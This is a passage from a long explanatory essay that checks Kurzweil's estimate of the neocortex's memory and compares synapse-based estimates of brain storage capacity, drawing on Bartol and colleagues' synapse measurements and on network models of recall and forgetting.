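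Kurzweil's final total is about 30 times the number of patterns in the expert's own field. If that ratio and the 100 copies of each chunk stay the same, 10,000 chunks give 30 million patterns, 50,000 give 150 million and 300,000 give 900 million. Applying the ratio to everyone assumes other kinds of expertise resemble chess. Gobet and Simon cite evidence that experts in other fields also rely on recognizing patterns, but this doesn't mean a surgeon or a lawyer has as many chunks as a chess master.

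### The evidence for 100 copies

The estimate of 100 copies per chunk has much weaker support than the estimate of the number of chunks. It rests on plausible examples, such as the thousands of recognizers that Wadhawan describes for the face of a loved one. Some redundancy is likely, but we cannot tell from such examples whether the average is 3, 100 or 1,000 copies.

The chess research doesn't supply the missing number. CHREST has one entry for each chunk and still reproduces most of the players' results. Its chunks are tied to particular squares, so the same arrangement of pieces one square to the left is a different chunk. The 300,000 chunks therefore already include many variants. Since Kurzweil's copies are mostly variants too, multiplying such a count by 100 would count some variants twice.

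Learning time limits how the copies could arise. In Gobet and Simon's model, forming a new chunk takes about eight seconds, a figure from experiments on verbal learning. A master could acquire 300,000 chunks in about 670 hours, well within the thousands of hours that masters practice. The three million chunks implied by Kurzweil's total would take 278 days of continuous learning, which could be spread over a lifetime. But learning 300 million patterns one at a time would take 76 years without sleep. If the copies exist, the brain must make most of them at the same time as the original, or by some much faster process.

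People might also not need separate copies. One of Valiant's sets can lose some of its neurons, or receive an incomplete signal, and still be recognized if well over half of it fires. Kurzweil gives each chunk 100 recognizers of 100 neurons, or 10,000 neurons in all, which is the size of a large set in Valiant's model. Those 10,000 neurons could be counted as a hundred patterns that each need their own record, or as a single pattern that needs only one. Counted the second way, Kurzweil's 300 million patterns become three million.

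### Why the two counts agree

The agreement between Kurzweil's two counts looks like confirmation. If two surveyors measure a field by different methods and get the same area, they have good reason to trust the result. But each surveyor has measured something, whereas most of the factors in Kurzweil's counts are estimates that he could have set higher or lower:

neurons ÷ neurons per pattern = chunks in one field × ratio of all knowledge to that field × copies per chunk

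On the left, the number of neurons is known to within a factor of about two, and the number of neurons per pattern is an assumption. On the right, estimates of the number of chunks range from 10,000 to 300,000, the ratio of 30 is Kurzweil's judgment of how much else people know, and the number of copies is nearly a guess. With so many adjustable factors, it is almost always possible to find reasonable-looking values that make the two sides equal.

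For example, the corrected neuron count lowers the left side from 300 million to 160 million, and the two sides still agree because the right side was only ever "the low hundreds of millions". Larger changes could be absorbed by assuming a different recognizer size. With 10 copies per chunk instead of 100, the right side would be about 30 million, which recognizers of roughly 530 neurons would match. With 1,000 copies it would be three billion, and the recognizers would need about five neurons each. The evidence on columns and clusters is not firm enough to rule out recognizers of 530 neurons, and even five would be possible if single neurons can recognize hundreds of patterns.

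The agreement would count as evidence only if someone measured one of the free factors without relying on the others. The number of copies would be the most useful one to measure, because it has the least support and the total is proportional to it. An experimenter could in principle record from enough neurons to count the separate groups that respond to the same familiar face or chess position, and to see how many of those groups also respond to something else.

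## Checking the bytes per pattern and the range of the result

Kurzweil's 72-byte record leaves out some information that his own theory requires, and it may also store some addresses twice.

### Missing and repeated information

In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil gives every input a weight, an expected size and a variability, but the 72 bytes include only the weight. He illustrates the other two with the spoken words "step" and "steep", whose vowels are easy to confuse by sound but can be distinguished more reliably by length. In a recognizer for "steep", the vowel therefore has a long expected length and a high variability, because speakers can stretch it. The *t* has a short expected length and a low variability, because it is practically impossible to pronounce slowly. Kurzweil found that his speech recognition systems needed this information, so a machine built on his theory would presumably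 need it too.

At one byte each, the two numbers add 16 bytes for eight inputs, which brings the record to 88 bytes and the total to 26.4 gigabytes. One byte is enough for a size if each value is a fixed percentage larger than the one before. With steps of 5 percent, 256 values cover durations from a thousandth of a second to about four minutes.

In the theory, each recognizer also has a firing threshold, and downward signals can encourage or discourage a recognition. Adding one byte for the threshold and one for the strength of each downward link brings the record to 97 bytes. The order of the inputs takes no extra space, because the record can list A, P, P, L and E in that order.

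A recognizer needs more bytes while it is learning. After a thousand examples of a vowel, one more should change the vowel's expected length only slightly. If the change is smaller than the step between two one-byte values, rounding discards it, and the recognizer stops learning. Programmers usually avoid this by storing more digits during learning. With four bytes for each of the 33 learned values (24 for the inputs, eight for the downward links and one threshold), the record needs 196 bytes.

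A machine might also need an index to run fast. When a recognizer for E fires, the machine has to find the words that contain an E, either by searching every record or by keeping a list of those words. Every link has two ends, so if recognizers average eight inputs, they also average eight outputs. Listing the outputs adds another 32 bytes per recognizer.

Repeated addresses, by contrast, could make the record smaller. The APPLE recognizer takes an input from an E recognizer and sends its prediction of an E back down. If every downward link leads to one of the inputs, the same eight addresses can serve for both inputs and predictions, and Kurzweil's record shrinks to 40 bytes. That figure may be too low, because in his account APPLE alerts thousands of E recognizers and might take its input from only a few of them. But he also proposes that those recognizers share one tree of connections,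 so a single address could identify the tree.

| Contents of the record | Bytes | Total for 300 million patterns |
|---|---|---|
| One set of addresses for both directions, plus weights | 40 | 12 GB |
| Kurzweil's record | 72 | 21.6 GB |
| Adding expected sizes and variabilities | 88 | 26.4 GB |
| Adding thresholds and strengths of downward links | 97 | 29.1 GB |
| Using four bytes for every learned value | 196 | 58.8 GB |
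| Adding an index of outputs | 228 | 68.4 GB |

The largest of these totals is less than six times the smallest. Kurzweil wanted only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and none of these changes to the record would make much difference to his argument.

### More links per pattern

Kurzweil says much the same about the number of links. He acknowledges that some patterns have far more than eight, but argues that raising the average "does not significantly change the order of magnitude of the resulting estimate." An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Since the total is proportional to the number of links, he is right if the true average is 16 or 24 each way. At 80 the total is ten times his, and beyond that his claim fails:

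| Links each way | Bytes per pattern | Total for 300 million patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72 | 21.6 GB |
| 16 | 144 | 43.2 GB |
| 100 | 900 | 270 GB |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 2.7 TB |

Whether the average could be that high depends on the shared trees. Eight inputs are plenty for the letters of a typical word if each letter counts as one input, however many recognizers respond to it. But recognizers that feed into the same tree become interchangeable. Suppose 100 recognizers respond to variants of the letter E, and one of them responds to the way a particular friend writes it. If all 100 feed into one tree, the signal that reaches the word recognizers indicates that an E is present, but not whose E it is. A recognizer for the friend's handwriting needs its own link to that variant.

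The more the neocortex uses such differences, the more separate links it needs. If every pattern had a separate link to 100 variants of each of its eight parts, it would have 800 inputs. With 800 downward links per pattern as well, the total would be about 2.2 terabytes. Kurzweil uses variants to explain why people recognize things under new conditions, which gives some reason to expect separate links, but he does not say how many.

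### Storing every synapse

One link in Kurzweil's record records that APPLE takes an input from E, a relationship that might involve thousands of synapses in the brain. The other extreme is to store every synapse separately.

Kurzweil puts the number of connections at 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. *The Human Connectome* (2015), a blog post about the memory needed to model a brain, uses an average of 7,000. Identifying one of Kurzweil's 30 billion neurons takes 35 bits, so an address needs five bytes, and a one-byte weight makes six bytes per synapse:

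100 neurons × 7,000 synapses = 700,000 synapses per recognizer

700,000 synapses × 6 bytes = 4.2 million bytes per recognizer

300 million recognizers × 4.2 million bytes = 1.26 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes

The total is about 1.3 petabytes, or 58,000 times Kurzweil's estimate. The total doesn't depend on how many neurons make up a recognizer, because 30 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each have the same number of synapses however we group them.

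*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a forum post written with the help of a language model, makes a similar calculation. It allows about 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses in the whole brain, to record what the synapse connects, its strength, its type and its position on the receiving cell, which gives a total of roughly 2 petabytes. This checks the arithmetic more than the assumptions, since the method is the same and the inputs are similar. For an emulation that runs and learns, the post estimates 3 to 5 petabytes, because the machine must also store temporary values that determine how each synapse will change.

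The number of synapses is also uncertain. With the more careful count of 16 billion cortical neurons, 7,000 synapses per neuron would require about 670 terabytes. But Valiant estimated 24,000 to 80,000 synapses per cortical neuron, which would raise the figure to 2.3 to 7.7 petabytes.

### When 16 links can replace 700,000 synapses

Each link in Kurzweil's record replaces about 44,000 synapses. He defends this kind of simplification by pointing out that models often become simpler at a higher level. An engineer can use a formula or two to describe a circuit that multiplies two numbers, although the circuit contains hundreds of transistors. Kurzweil also quotes Herbert Simon, who said in 1973 that he could explain one of his programs with the code as he wrote it, the same program in machine code, or the equations for the electricity in the computer. Simon thought the first was obviously the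 best description.

In both examples, the details can be left out for a specific reason. Simon's code can replace the machine code because a computer can regenerate the machine code from it. The formula can replace the circuit because small differences between transistors do not affect the answer. We can't assume either about memory, because the differences between synapses may be what a person has learned. For example, Kurzweil says that a few pages of equations are enough to describe a speech recognition program, but those pages would not contain the values the program had learned from thousands of hours of recordings, and a memory estimate has to include those values.

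For 16 links to be enough, most of the synapses must carry no separate information. The hundred neurons in a recognizer can have at most 100 × 99 = 9,900 connections among themselves. Even at five synapses per connection, that is only about 50,000 synapses, or 7 percent of the total. If this internal wiring is the same in every recognizer, the machine can store it once, but the other 650,000 synapses still bring signals from elsewhere.

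Those synapses would have to come in large bundles, each delivering a single signal. Kurzweil's redundancy could produce such bundles. Suppose a recognizer receives eight signals from below and eight predictions from above, each signal comes from 100 copies, and every copy connects to all 100 neurons in the recognizer:

16 signals × 100 copies × 100 neurons = 160,000 connections

At about four synapses per connection, this accounts for 640,000 synapses, almost exactly the number left over. So 16 links could in principle represent 700,000 synapses, but only if the synapses within a bundle are interchangeable, meaning that the recognizer would work just as well if each synapse had the average strength of its bundle.

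In Hawkins and Ahmad's model, a neuron responds to combinations of inputs that arrive close together on one dendritic branch. Two synapses from the same source can therefore have different effects if they are on different branches, and averaging them would erase what the neuron had learned. But if Merkle is right about redundancy, some synapses may hold no learned information.

Researchers who want to emulate brains face the same choice. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define whole brain emulation as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail." According to *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*, the computing power required rises if important computation happens at a scale smaller than the synapse, and may fall if programmers can treat groups of neurons as single units. Storage depends on the level of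 detail in the same way.

A simulation could help settle the matter. Researchers could build a detailed model of a piece of cortex whose wiring they had mapped, replace the individual strengths in each bundle with their average, and see whether the model still recognized the same things. If it did, they could try larger bundles until it began to fail. They would then know how many separate values that piece of cortex needs, at least for the patterns they tested.

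### Finding the factor that matters most

A low estimate multiplies 160 million recognizers, based on the better neuron count, by 40 bytes each to get 6.4 gigabytes. Storing every synapse would take 1.26 petabytes, about 197,000 times as much.

A range this wide is easier to understand on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies by ten. Factors that multiply in the ordinary calculation add up on this scale, so we can see how much each one contributes:

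| Change | Factor | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| From 160 million to 300 million recognizers | 1.9 | 0.27 |
| From 40 to 72 bytes per recognizer | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| From 16 links to 700,000 synapses | 58,000 | 4.77 |
| **Low case to high case** | **197,000** | **5.3** |

The choice between links and synapses accounts for 90 percent of the range. Counting neurons more accurately or agreeing on the layout of the record would barely narrow it.

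The middle of the range also depends on the scale. The ordinary average of the low and high cases is about 630 terabytes, which is half the high case and almost 100,000 times the low one. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is 2.8 terabytes, about 440 times the low case and 1/440 of the high case. This midpoint would be a reasonable guess only if we had equal reason to doubt both ends.

The same method works for errors in a single estimate. Suppose the number of patterns could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the layout of the record also by a factor of two, and the number of links by a factor of ten. If all three errors go the same way, the result is wrong by 2 × 2 × 10 = 40. If they are independent, they will often partly cancel. The usual way to combine independent errors is to take their logarithms (0.3, 0.3 and 1), square them, add the squares and take the square root:

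√(0.3² + 0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.09

A typical error is a factor of about 12 (10^1.09). Knowing the number of patterns exactly would reduce this only to 11, while narrowing the uncertainty about links from a factor of ten to a factor of three would reduce it to about four. Effort is therefore best spent on links, the largest source of uncertainty, even if another quantity is easier to measure.

The rule for independent errors does not apply when one factor affects another. If neurons can belong to many patterns, there could be anywhere from 1.6 million to 3.2 billion patterns, which at 72 bytes each would take 115 megabytes to 230 gigabytes. Multiplying 3.2 billion patterns by 4.2 megabytes would be wrong, because the product of over 13 petabytes counts most synapses many times, once for each pattern that uses them. When the machine stores every synapse, the total does not depend on the number of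 patterns.

The result of Kurzweil's method is therefore best given as roughly 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, along with the assumption that separates the two ends. The figure of 21.6 billion bytes implies three digits of precision, but even the order of magnitude depends on how much a synapse contributes.

### Kurzweil's other estimates

Kurzweil has published figures across most of this range and beyond it. The largest describe the physical brain. In a 2005 book he allowed 10,000 bits for each of 10<sup>14</sup> connections, to record the pattern of connections and the concentrations of the chemicals that carry signals across them. The total is 10<sup>18</sup> bits, or 125 petabytes, which is about a hundred times the result above for storing every synapse. He assumed half as many synapses but allowed 1,250 bytes for each one instead of six.

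In a later talk, Kurzweil (2007) said that it would take "thousands of trillions of bytes", or several petabytes, to characterize the state of a mature brain, and that this might be low. He also said that the brain's design takes up 50 to 100 million bytes and is a billion times simpler than the brain itself. Together, these figures would put the brain at 50 to 100 petabytes, much closer to his figure from 2005.

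These estimates do not contradict the 20 billion bytes, because they are for a full description of the brain's state. That description would include the thousands of ion channels (pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane) that Kurzweil counts at each connection. Many of those details may have nothing to do with what a person remembers. The 20 billion bytes are meant to be enough for a machine that does the same job as the neocortex without copying its cells.

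The same 2005 book contains another estimate, and this one does conflict with the later figure. Kurzweil called it a person's functional memory and built it from chunks. He assumed that an expert's 100,000 chunks are 1 percent of everything the expert knows, which gives 10 million chunks in all, and allowed a million bits for each:

10<sup>7</sup> chunks × 10<sup>6</sup> bits = 10<sup>13</sup> bits, or 1.25 terabytes

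That is 58 times the 21.6 billion bytes he calculated in 2012, although both figures are estimates of the memory a computer needs to match what a person can do. The earlier estimate is larger partly because it has 3.3 times as many chunks. At 100 copies per chunk, the 300 million patterns of 2012 represent only 3 million chunks. The earlier estimate also allows a million bits, or 125,000 bytes, for each chunk, which is 17 times the 7,200 bytes that 100 copies take up at 72 bytes each.

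Kurzweil estimated the same quantity in two ways. In 2005, he based the million bits on his experience of building systems that store such chunks. In 2012, he counted the fields in an imagined record. A real program may need much data that such a record leaves out, or his older systems may have stored their chunks inefficiently. One could find out by building a recognizer from the 72-byte record and testing whether it can learn to tell "step" from "steep".

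## Estimating capacity from synapses

Most of the petabyte needed to list every synapse goes on addresses. Estimates of storage capacity usually leave the addresses out, on the assumption that learning changes the strength of connections more than their layout. The calculation then has three factors:

*C* = *S* × *b* × *u*

*C* is the capacity in bits, *S* the number of synapses, *b* the number of bits one synapse can hold in its strength, and *u* the share of those bits that the brain can recall. Many published estimates leave out *u*, which amounts to assuming the brain can recall everything its synapses hold.

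### The number of synapses

AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* estimates that the whole brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. For the neocortex alone, multiplying 16 billion neurons by an average of 7,000 synapses each gives 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup>. We can also multiply synapse density by volume. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* uses an average of 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> synapses per cubic centimeter of cortex, which is about the same in small and large brains. At that density, a human cortex with 350 to 550 cubic centimeters of gray matter would have 1.75 to 2.75 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses.

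A round figure of 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> lies between the two results. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and Valiant's higher estimates of synapses per neuron would raise it to between 3.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 1.3 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The total capacity changes in proportion to this figure.

### How many strengths a synapse can have

The best-known measurement of *b* comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015). They used electron microscope images to reconstruct everything in a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometer block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories of facts and events. The block contained 449 synapses, including 287 on spines that lay entirely inside it.

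An axon, the output fiber of a neuron, occasionally makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same pulses and belong to the same receiving neuron, so they have had nearly the same history. If experience sets the size of a synapse, the two should be the same size, and any difference between them indicates how imprecise the process is.

Bartol and colleagues found ten suitable pairs in the block and seven more in tissue from two other rats. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the two spine-head volumes by their average. The median was 0.083, and small synapses matched as closely as large ones. Synapses that shared an axon but were on different dendrites had a value of 0.39 and resembled each other no more than random pairs did, so a shared axon alone does not explain the matching.

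The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. To work out how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range, Bartol and colleagues used the formula

number of sizes = ln 60 ÷ ln(1 + 2 × *v* × *z*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *v* is the variation of 0.083, and *z* is 1.015, the number of standard deviations either side of the average that covers 69 percent of a bell curve. The expression in brackets comes to 1.17, so each size is 17 percent larger than the one before, and 26 steps cover the range. This gives the 4.7 bits per synapse that the press reported.

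The 69 percent is a convention from research on perception. A stricter standard of 76 percent gave 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. But with the 69 percent standard, nearly a third of the synapses that belong to one size would look like a neighboring size, and such errors cost information. If they follow the bell curve, the size of a synapse conveys about

log<sub>2</sub>(ln 60 ÷ (4.13 × 0.083)) = 3.6 bits,

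where 4.13 standard deviations is the effective width of a bell curve in information theory.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalyzed the block with a different method. They sorted the spine heads by size and started a new group whenever the next head differed too much from the smallest in the current group. This produced 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4. If all 24 sizes were equally common, they would hold 4.59 bits. Because some were more common than others, they hold 4.1 bits, as much as 17 equally common sizes would.

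Samavat and colleagues used a variation of 0.12, from the ten pairs in the block. Much of the increase from 0.083 may be due to how they calculated the standard deviation. They applied the usual correction for small samples, which always multiplies the standard deviation of a pair of values by 1.41, and 0.083 × 1.41 is 0.117.

A single unusual spine has little effect on the new method's estimate. When Samavat and colleagues added one very large spine head from an older study, the number of sizes rose from 24 to 25 with the new method and from 26 to 39 with the 2015 method. Even the larger increase would add only 0.6 bits per synapse.

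Another approach gives lower values. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several mammals and brain regions, and 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in the rat hippocampus. Storage capacity may also change with experience. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* compares stimulated and unstimulated hemispheres of adult rat brains and reports that strong stimulation increases the capacity of the synapses it affects.

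Evidence from the neocortex supports a value as low as one bit per synapse. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a map of mouse visual cortex with 17,500 times the volume of the block from the rat. Synapse sizes there fit a model that combines two states, small and large, with continuous variation. When two synapses connected the same pair of neurons, they were usually in the same state, but the continuous variation usually differed. If shared history determines only a synapse's state, the remaining variation in size may have nothing to do with memory.

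Multiplying *b* by the number of synapses also assumes that each synapse varies independently, but the matched pairs do not. If two synapses always have the same size, the second adds no information. Such pairs are uncommon in the hippocampus, but Bartol and colleagues note that some pairs of neurons in the neocortex are connected by four to eight synapses. If all the synapses in each such group had the same strength, and most synapses belonged to such groups, the capacity would fall by a factor of four to eight. Their strengths may differ, however, because synapses on different branches of a neuron may have had different histories.

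### How 4.7 bits became a petabyte

Bartol and colleagues' result implies the following capacity for the neocortex:

1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 4.7 bits = 7.05 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, or 88 terabytes

The press reported more than ten times as much. In the Salk Institute's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* (2016), Terrence Sejnowski, a senior author on the study, said the measurements had raised conservative estimates tenfold, "to at least a petabyte". The press release contains no calculation. Popular Science's *The Human Brain Could Store 10 Times More Memories Than Previously Thought* reported that 4.7 bits per synapse across the whole brain would come to about a petabyte, but warned that rat brains are not exactly the same as human ones.

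At 4.7 bits per synapse, 100 trillion synapses in the whole brain would hold 59 terabytes, and the top of AI Impacts' range of synapse counts would give 188 terabytes. Both are well short of a petabyte, which would require 1.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.

The petabyte figure probably comes from the reported tenfold increase. According to Scientific American, the comparison was with an earlier model that had only three sizes of synapse. Going from three to 26 is roughly a tenfold increase in sizes, but only a threefold increase in bits, from 1.6 to 4.7 per synapse. AI Impacts quotes a journalist's report that most computational neuroscientists put human storage at between 10 and 100 terabytes. Multiplying the upper figure by ten gives exactly a petabyte, but this confuses the number of sizes with the number of bits. The 100-terabyte estimate also already allows eight bits for each of 100 trillion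 synapses, which is more than 4.7.

The units may also have been mixed up. AI Impacts' range includes 2.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, which at 4.7 bits each would store about 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or one petabit (125 terabytes).

An even larger figure, 2.5 petabytes, circulated before the Salk study. Neatorama's *What is the Maximum Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?* (2010) reprints an answer by Paul Reber, who started from a billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each. He wrote that capacity grows exponentially, to around 2.5 petabytes, because each neuron helps with many memories. That would be 20,000 bits for each of his trillion connections. Neurons can take part in many memories, but this does not increase the number of bits their synapses can hold.

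Later authors have used smaller numbers. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, a 2026 paper, reports an upper bound of 62 terabytes, based on about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses at 5 bits each.

### Why recall returns less than synapses hold

An experimenter with a microscope could measure the size of each synapse separately, but the brain cannot, because a neuron adds up the signals from thousands of synapses and each synapse takes part in many memories. The memories therefore interfere with one another.

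In *Resource Requirements of Standard and Programmable Nets*, McClelland explains this with a simple network by David Willshaw. It has a switch between every input and every output. To learn a pair of patterns, the network turns on the switch between each active input and each active output. During recall, an output turns on only if it receives a signal from every active input.

A wrong output turns on when other pairs happen to have turned on all the switches it needs. After the network has learned *r* random pairs, the probability that any particular switch is on is

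*p* = 1 − (1 − *m*<sub>i</sub>*m*<sub>o</sub> ÷ *n*<sub>i</sub>*n*<sub>o</sub>)<sup>*r*</sup>

where *n*<sub>i</sub> and *n*<sub>o</sub> are the numbers of inputs and outputs, and *m*<sub>i</sub> and *m*<sub>o</sub> are the numbers active in each pattern. A wrong output needs *m*<sub>i</sub> switches to be on, which has a probability of *p* to the power *m*<sub>i</sub>. If we accept an average of one wrong output per recall, and *m*<sub>i</sub> is about log<sub>2</sub> *n*<sub>o</sub>, the number of pairs can be at most

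*r* = 0.69 × *n*<sub>i</sub>*n*<sub>o</sub> ÷ *m*<sub>i</sub>*m*<sub>o</sub>

With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 10 of each active, the network can store about 6,900 pairs. Half the switches are then on, and each wrong output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of turning on. Storing twice as many pairs would produce about 55 wrong outputs at each recall, far outnumbering the 10 correct ones.

Specifying which 10 of 1,000 outputs are active takes 78 bits. The 6,900 pairs therefore contain about 540,000 bits, which the network stores in a million switches, or just over half a bit per switch. Occasional wrong outputs lower this figure slightly. Very large networks of this type approach 0.69 bits per switch.

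*Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* gives a more general measure, which also allows for errors:

bits per synapse = *M* × *n* × *T*(*q*, *q*<sub>01</sub>, *q*<sub>10</sub>) ÷ number of synapses

*M* is the number of memories, and *n* is the number of neurons whose activity the network has to recall. *T* is the information that the recalled state of one neuron gives about its original state. *T* depends on the fraction *q* of neurons that are active, the probability *q*<sub>01</sub> that an inactive neuron is recalled as active, and the probability *q*<sub>10</sub> of the opposite error.

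Hopfield's network shows that having many strengths per connection does not prevent interference. Each of its *N* neurons is in state +1 or −1, and the strength of the connection between neurons *i* and *j* is

*w*<sub>*ij*</sub> = sum over all stored patterns of *x*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*j*</sub>

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and *x*<sub>*j*</sub> are the states of the two neurons in a pattern. When the network recalls one of *P* patterns, that pattern pushes each neuron toward the right state with a force of about *N*. The other patterns push in random directions and add up to a typical force of √(*PN*). The ratio of signal to noise is √(*N* ÷ *P*), so every additional pattern makes recall less reliable. Physicists calculated in the 1980s that it collapses when *P* exceeds about 0.14 *N*.

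A network of 1,000 neurons can recall at most about 140 patterns of 1,000 bits each. It has about a million connections, so it recalls 0.14 bits per connection. Each connection's strength is a sum of 140 values of +1 or −1 and takes about 4.6 bits to record, almost the same as Bartol and colleagues' value for a real synapse. The network therefore recalls only 3 percent as many bits as its connection strengths take to record.

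Hopfield's rule for setting the strengths is not the best possible. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated how much a neuron could store if its strengths were set ideally. For random patterns that require a "yes" as often as a "no", she found a limit of two patterns per input, or two bits per synapse, even if the strengths have unlimited precision. At two bits per synapse, the neocortex would hold 37.5 terabytes.

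The number of active neurons also matters. *The storage and recall of memories in the hippocampo-cortical system* extends Hopfield's approach to neurons with varying firing rates and incomplete connections. The number of patterns the network can retrieve is proportional to the number of modifiable synapses each neuron receives from others in the network, and increases roughly with 1 ÷ *a*. The sparseness *a* is

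*a* = (average of *r*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>2</sup> ÷ average of *r*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup>

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the firing rate of neuron *i*. If neurons are simply on or off, *a* is the fraction that are on. A network can thus store more patterns when fewer neurons are active in each one, but each pattern contains less information. A choice of 500 neurons out of 1,000 carries about 995 bits, and a choice of 10 only 78. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, therefore calculate both the number of patterns and the bits per synapse. *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime* (2026) points out that the settings that give the most patterns do not necessarily make the best use of the synapses.

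Some low estimates use a figure of 0.16 bits per synapse, which comes from simulations by Staelin and Staelin (2011) in *Models for Neural Spike Computation and Cognition*. They simulated neurons with 200 to 10,000 synapses, each either weak or strong. While a neuron was learning, synapses whose signals helped make it fire became strong. The neuron then raised its threshold so that it would respond mainly to patterns it had already seen. They counted only the information that the neuron's responses gave about those patterns, and the best settings yielded about 0.16 bits per synapse.

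| Basis of the estimate | Bits per synapse | Total for 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses |
|---|---|---|
| 26 sizes (Bartol and colleagues) | 4.7 | 88 TB |
| 24 sizes in unequal use (Samavat and colleagues) | 4.1 | 77 TB |
| Spines in several mammals and regions | 1.9 to 3.4 | 36 to 64 TB |
| Two sizes | 1 | 19 TB |
| Simulated recall (Staelin and Staelin) | 0.16 | 3 TB |

Only the last row of the table allows for recall, and its figure is still about 24,000 times Landauer's estimate of what people learn. The actual capacity could be lower than that figure, because a network may have to use its synapses less efficiently than Staelin and Staelin's isolated neurons.

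Willshaw's network needs a connection from every input to every output, but real neurons have only thousands of connections. McClelland considered random networks in which each pattern has 1,000 active inputs and 1,000 active outputs. Such a network could store only about 150 pairs with 1,000 connections per neuron, however many neurons it had, and about 15,000 pairs with 10,000 connections per neuron.

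To fix this, he added two layers of relay neurons so that each input could reach a million others indirectly. The network could then store a million pairs and would fit in the human cortex, but it would need about 10<sup>12</sup> connections between the relay layers. Each output pattern, 1,000 active neurons out of a million, contains about 11,400 bits. Even with perfect recall, a million such patterns come to only about 0.01 bits per connection.

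### New memories overwrite old ones

The strength of a real synapse has an upper and a lower limit. As changes accumulate, the strength eventually reaches one of these limits, and new memories then erase old ones.

A simple model shows how fast this happens. Suppose each of *N* synapses is either weak or strong, and each new memory resets a random fraction *q* of them. Right after learning, about *qN* more synapses than expected by chance agree with the memory. The number that agree by chance varies by about √*N*, so the initial ratio of signal to noise is *q*√*N*. Every later memory removes a fraction *q* of the remaining signal. After *t* more memories, the ratio is

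*q* × √*N* × e<sup>−*qt*</sup>

and it falls to 1 when *t* = ln(*q*√*N*) ÷ *q*.

With a million synapses, if each memory resets 10 percent of them, a memory's trace lasts for only 46 further memories. Resetting 1 percent makes the trace weaker at first, but it lasts for 230. The best value of *q*, about 0.27 percent, increases this to 368. If the strengths had no limits, the same million synapses could keep a trace of about a million memories by this standard.

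Memories can last longer if synapses have more than two possible strengths. In 2007 the neuroscientists Stefano Fusi and L. F. Abbott found that a memory's lifetime can grow with the square of the number of strengths, but only if strengthening and weakening are exactly balanced. With 26 strengths, a small imbalance could cancel most of the gain.

However, a shorter lifetime does not have to mean fewer bits. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated how much information synapses with a limited number of strengths can store, using the best learning rule for each case. Below a critical number of synapses per neuron, comparable to the numbers found in biology, these synapses stored about as much as synapses without that limit. Overwriting may therefore affect which memories a person keeps more than how much the person remembers in total.

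### Synapses that change without learning

If the size of a synapse drifts for reasons unrelated to experience, some of its apparent information is noise. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* suggests that spontaneous fluctuations may account for much of the continuous variation in size. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* describes one possible cause, random changes in the number of receptors in a spine's membrane. Over time these changes can erase what a synapse has stored, and the brain must use energy to prevent that loss.

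Bartol and colleagues' method allows for part of this problem. If the two synapses of a pair drift separately, they become less alike, which lowers the estimate, so the 4.7 bits already account for independent drift. But the paired synapses were only a few micrometers apart, and anything that affects a whole stretch of dendrite could change both in the same way. The block of tissue was too small to test pairs that were farther apart.

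A microscope image also shows a synapse at only one moment, so it cannot tell us whether a size will last for a minute or a decade. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many pulses a synapse would have to average over to reach the observed precision:

number of pulses = (1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *v*<sup>2</sup>)

Here *p* is the probability that a pulse makes the synapse release its chemicals, and *v* is again 0.083. A synapse that responds to one pulse in ten needs about 1,300 pulses, or 22 minutes at one pulse per second. This is a minimum for setting the size precisely, and does not cover how long the size then lasts. The same unreliability affects recall, because a single pulse gives very little information about a synapse's strength.

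Drift is less damaging when many synapses share a memory. If a thousand synapses each support it slightly, random changes in them partly cancel, and the memory can survive even though no synapse keeps its exact size. But the synapses then do not hold a thousand separate values, so the number of recallable bits is well below the physical maximum.

### Memory in the choice of connections

The estimates so far assume that learning changes only the strength of existing synapses. But synapses also appear and disappear in adult brains, so the pattern of connections between neurons could also store information.

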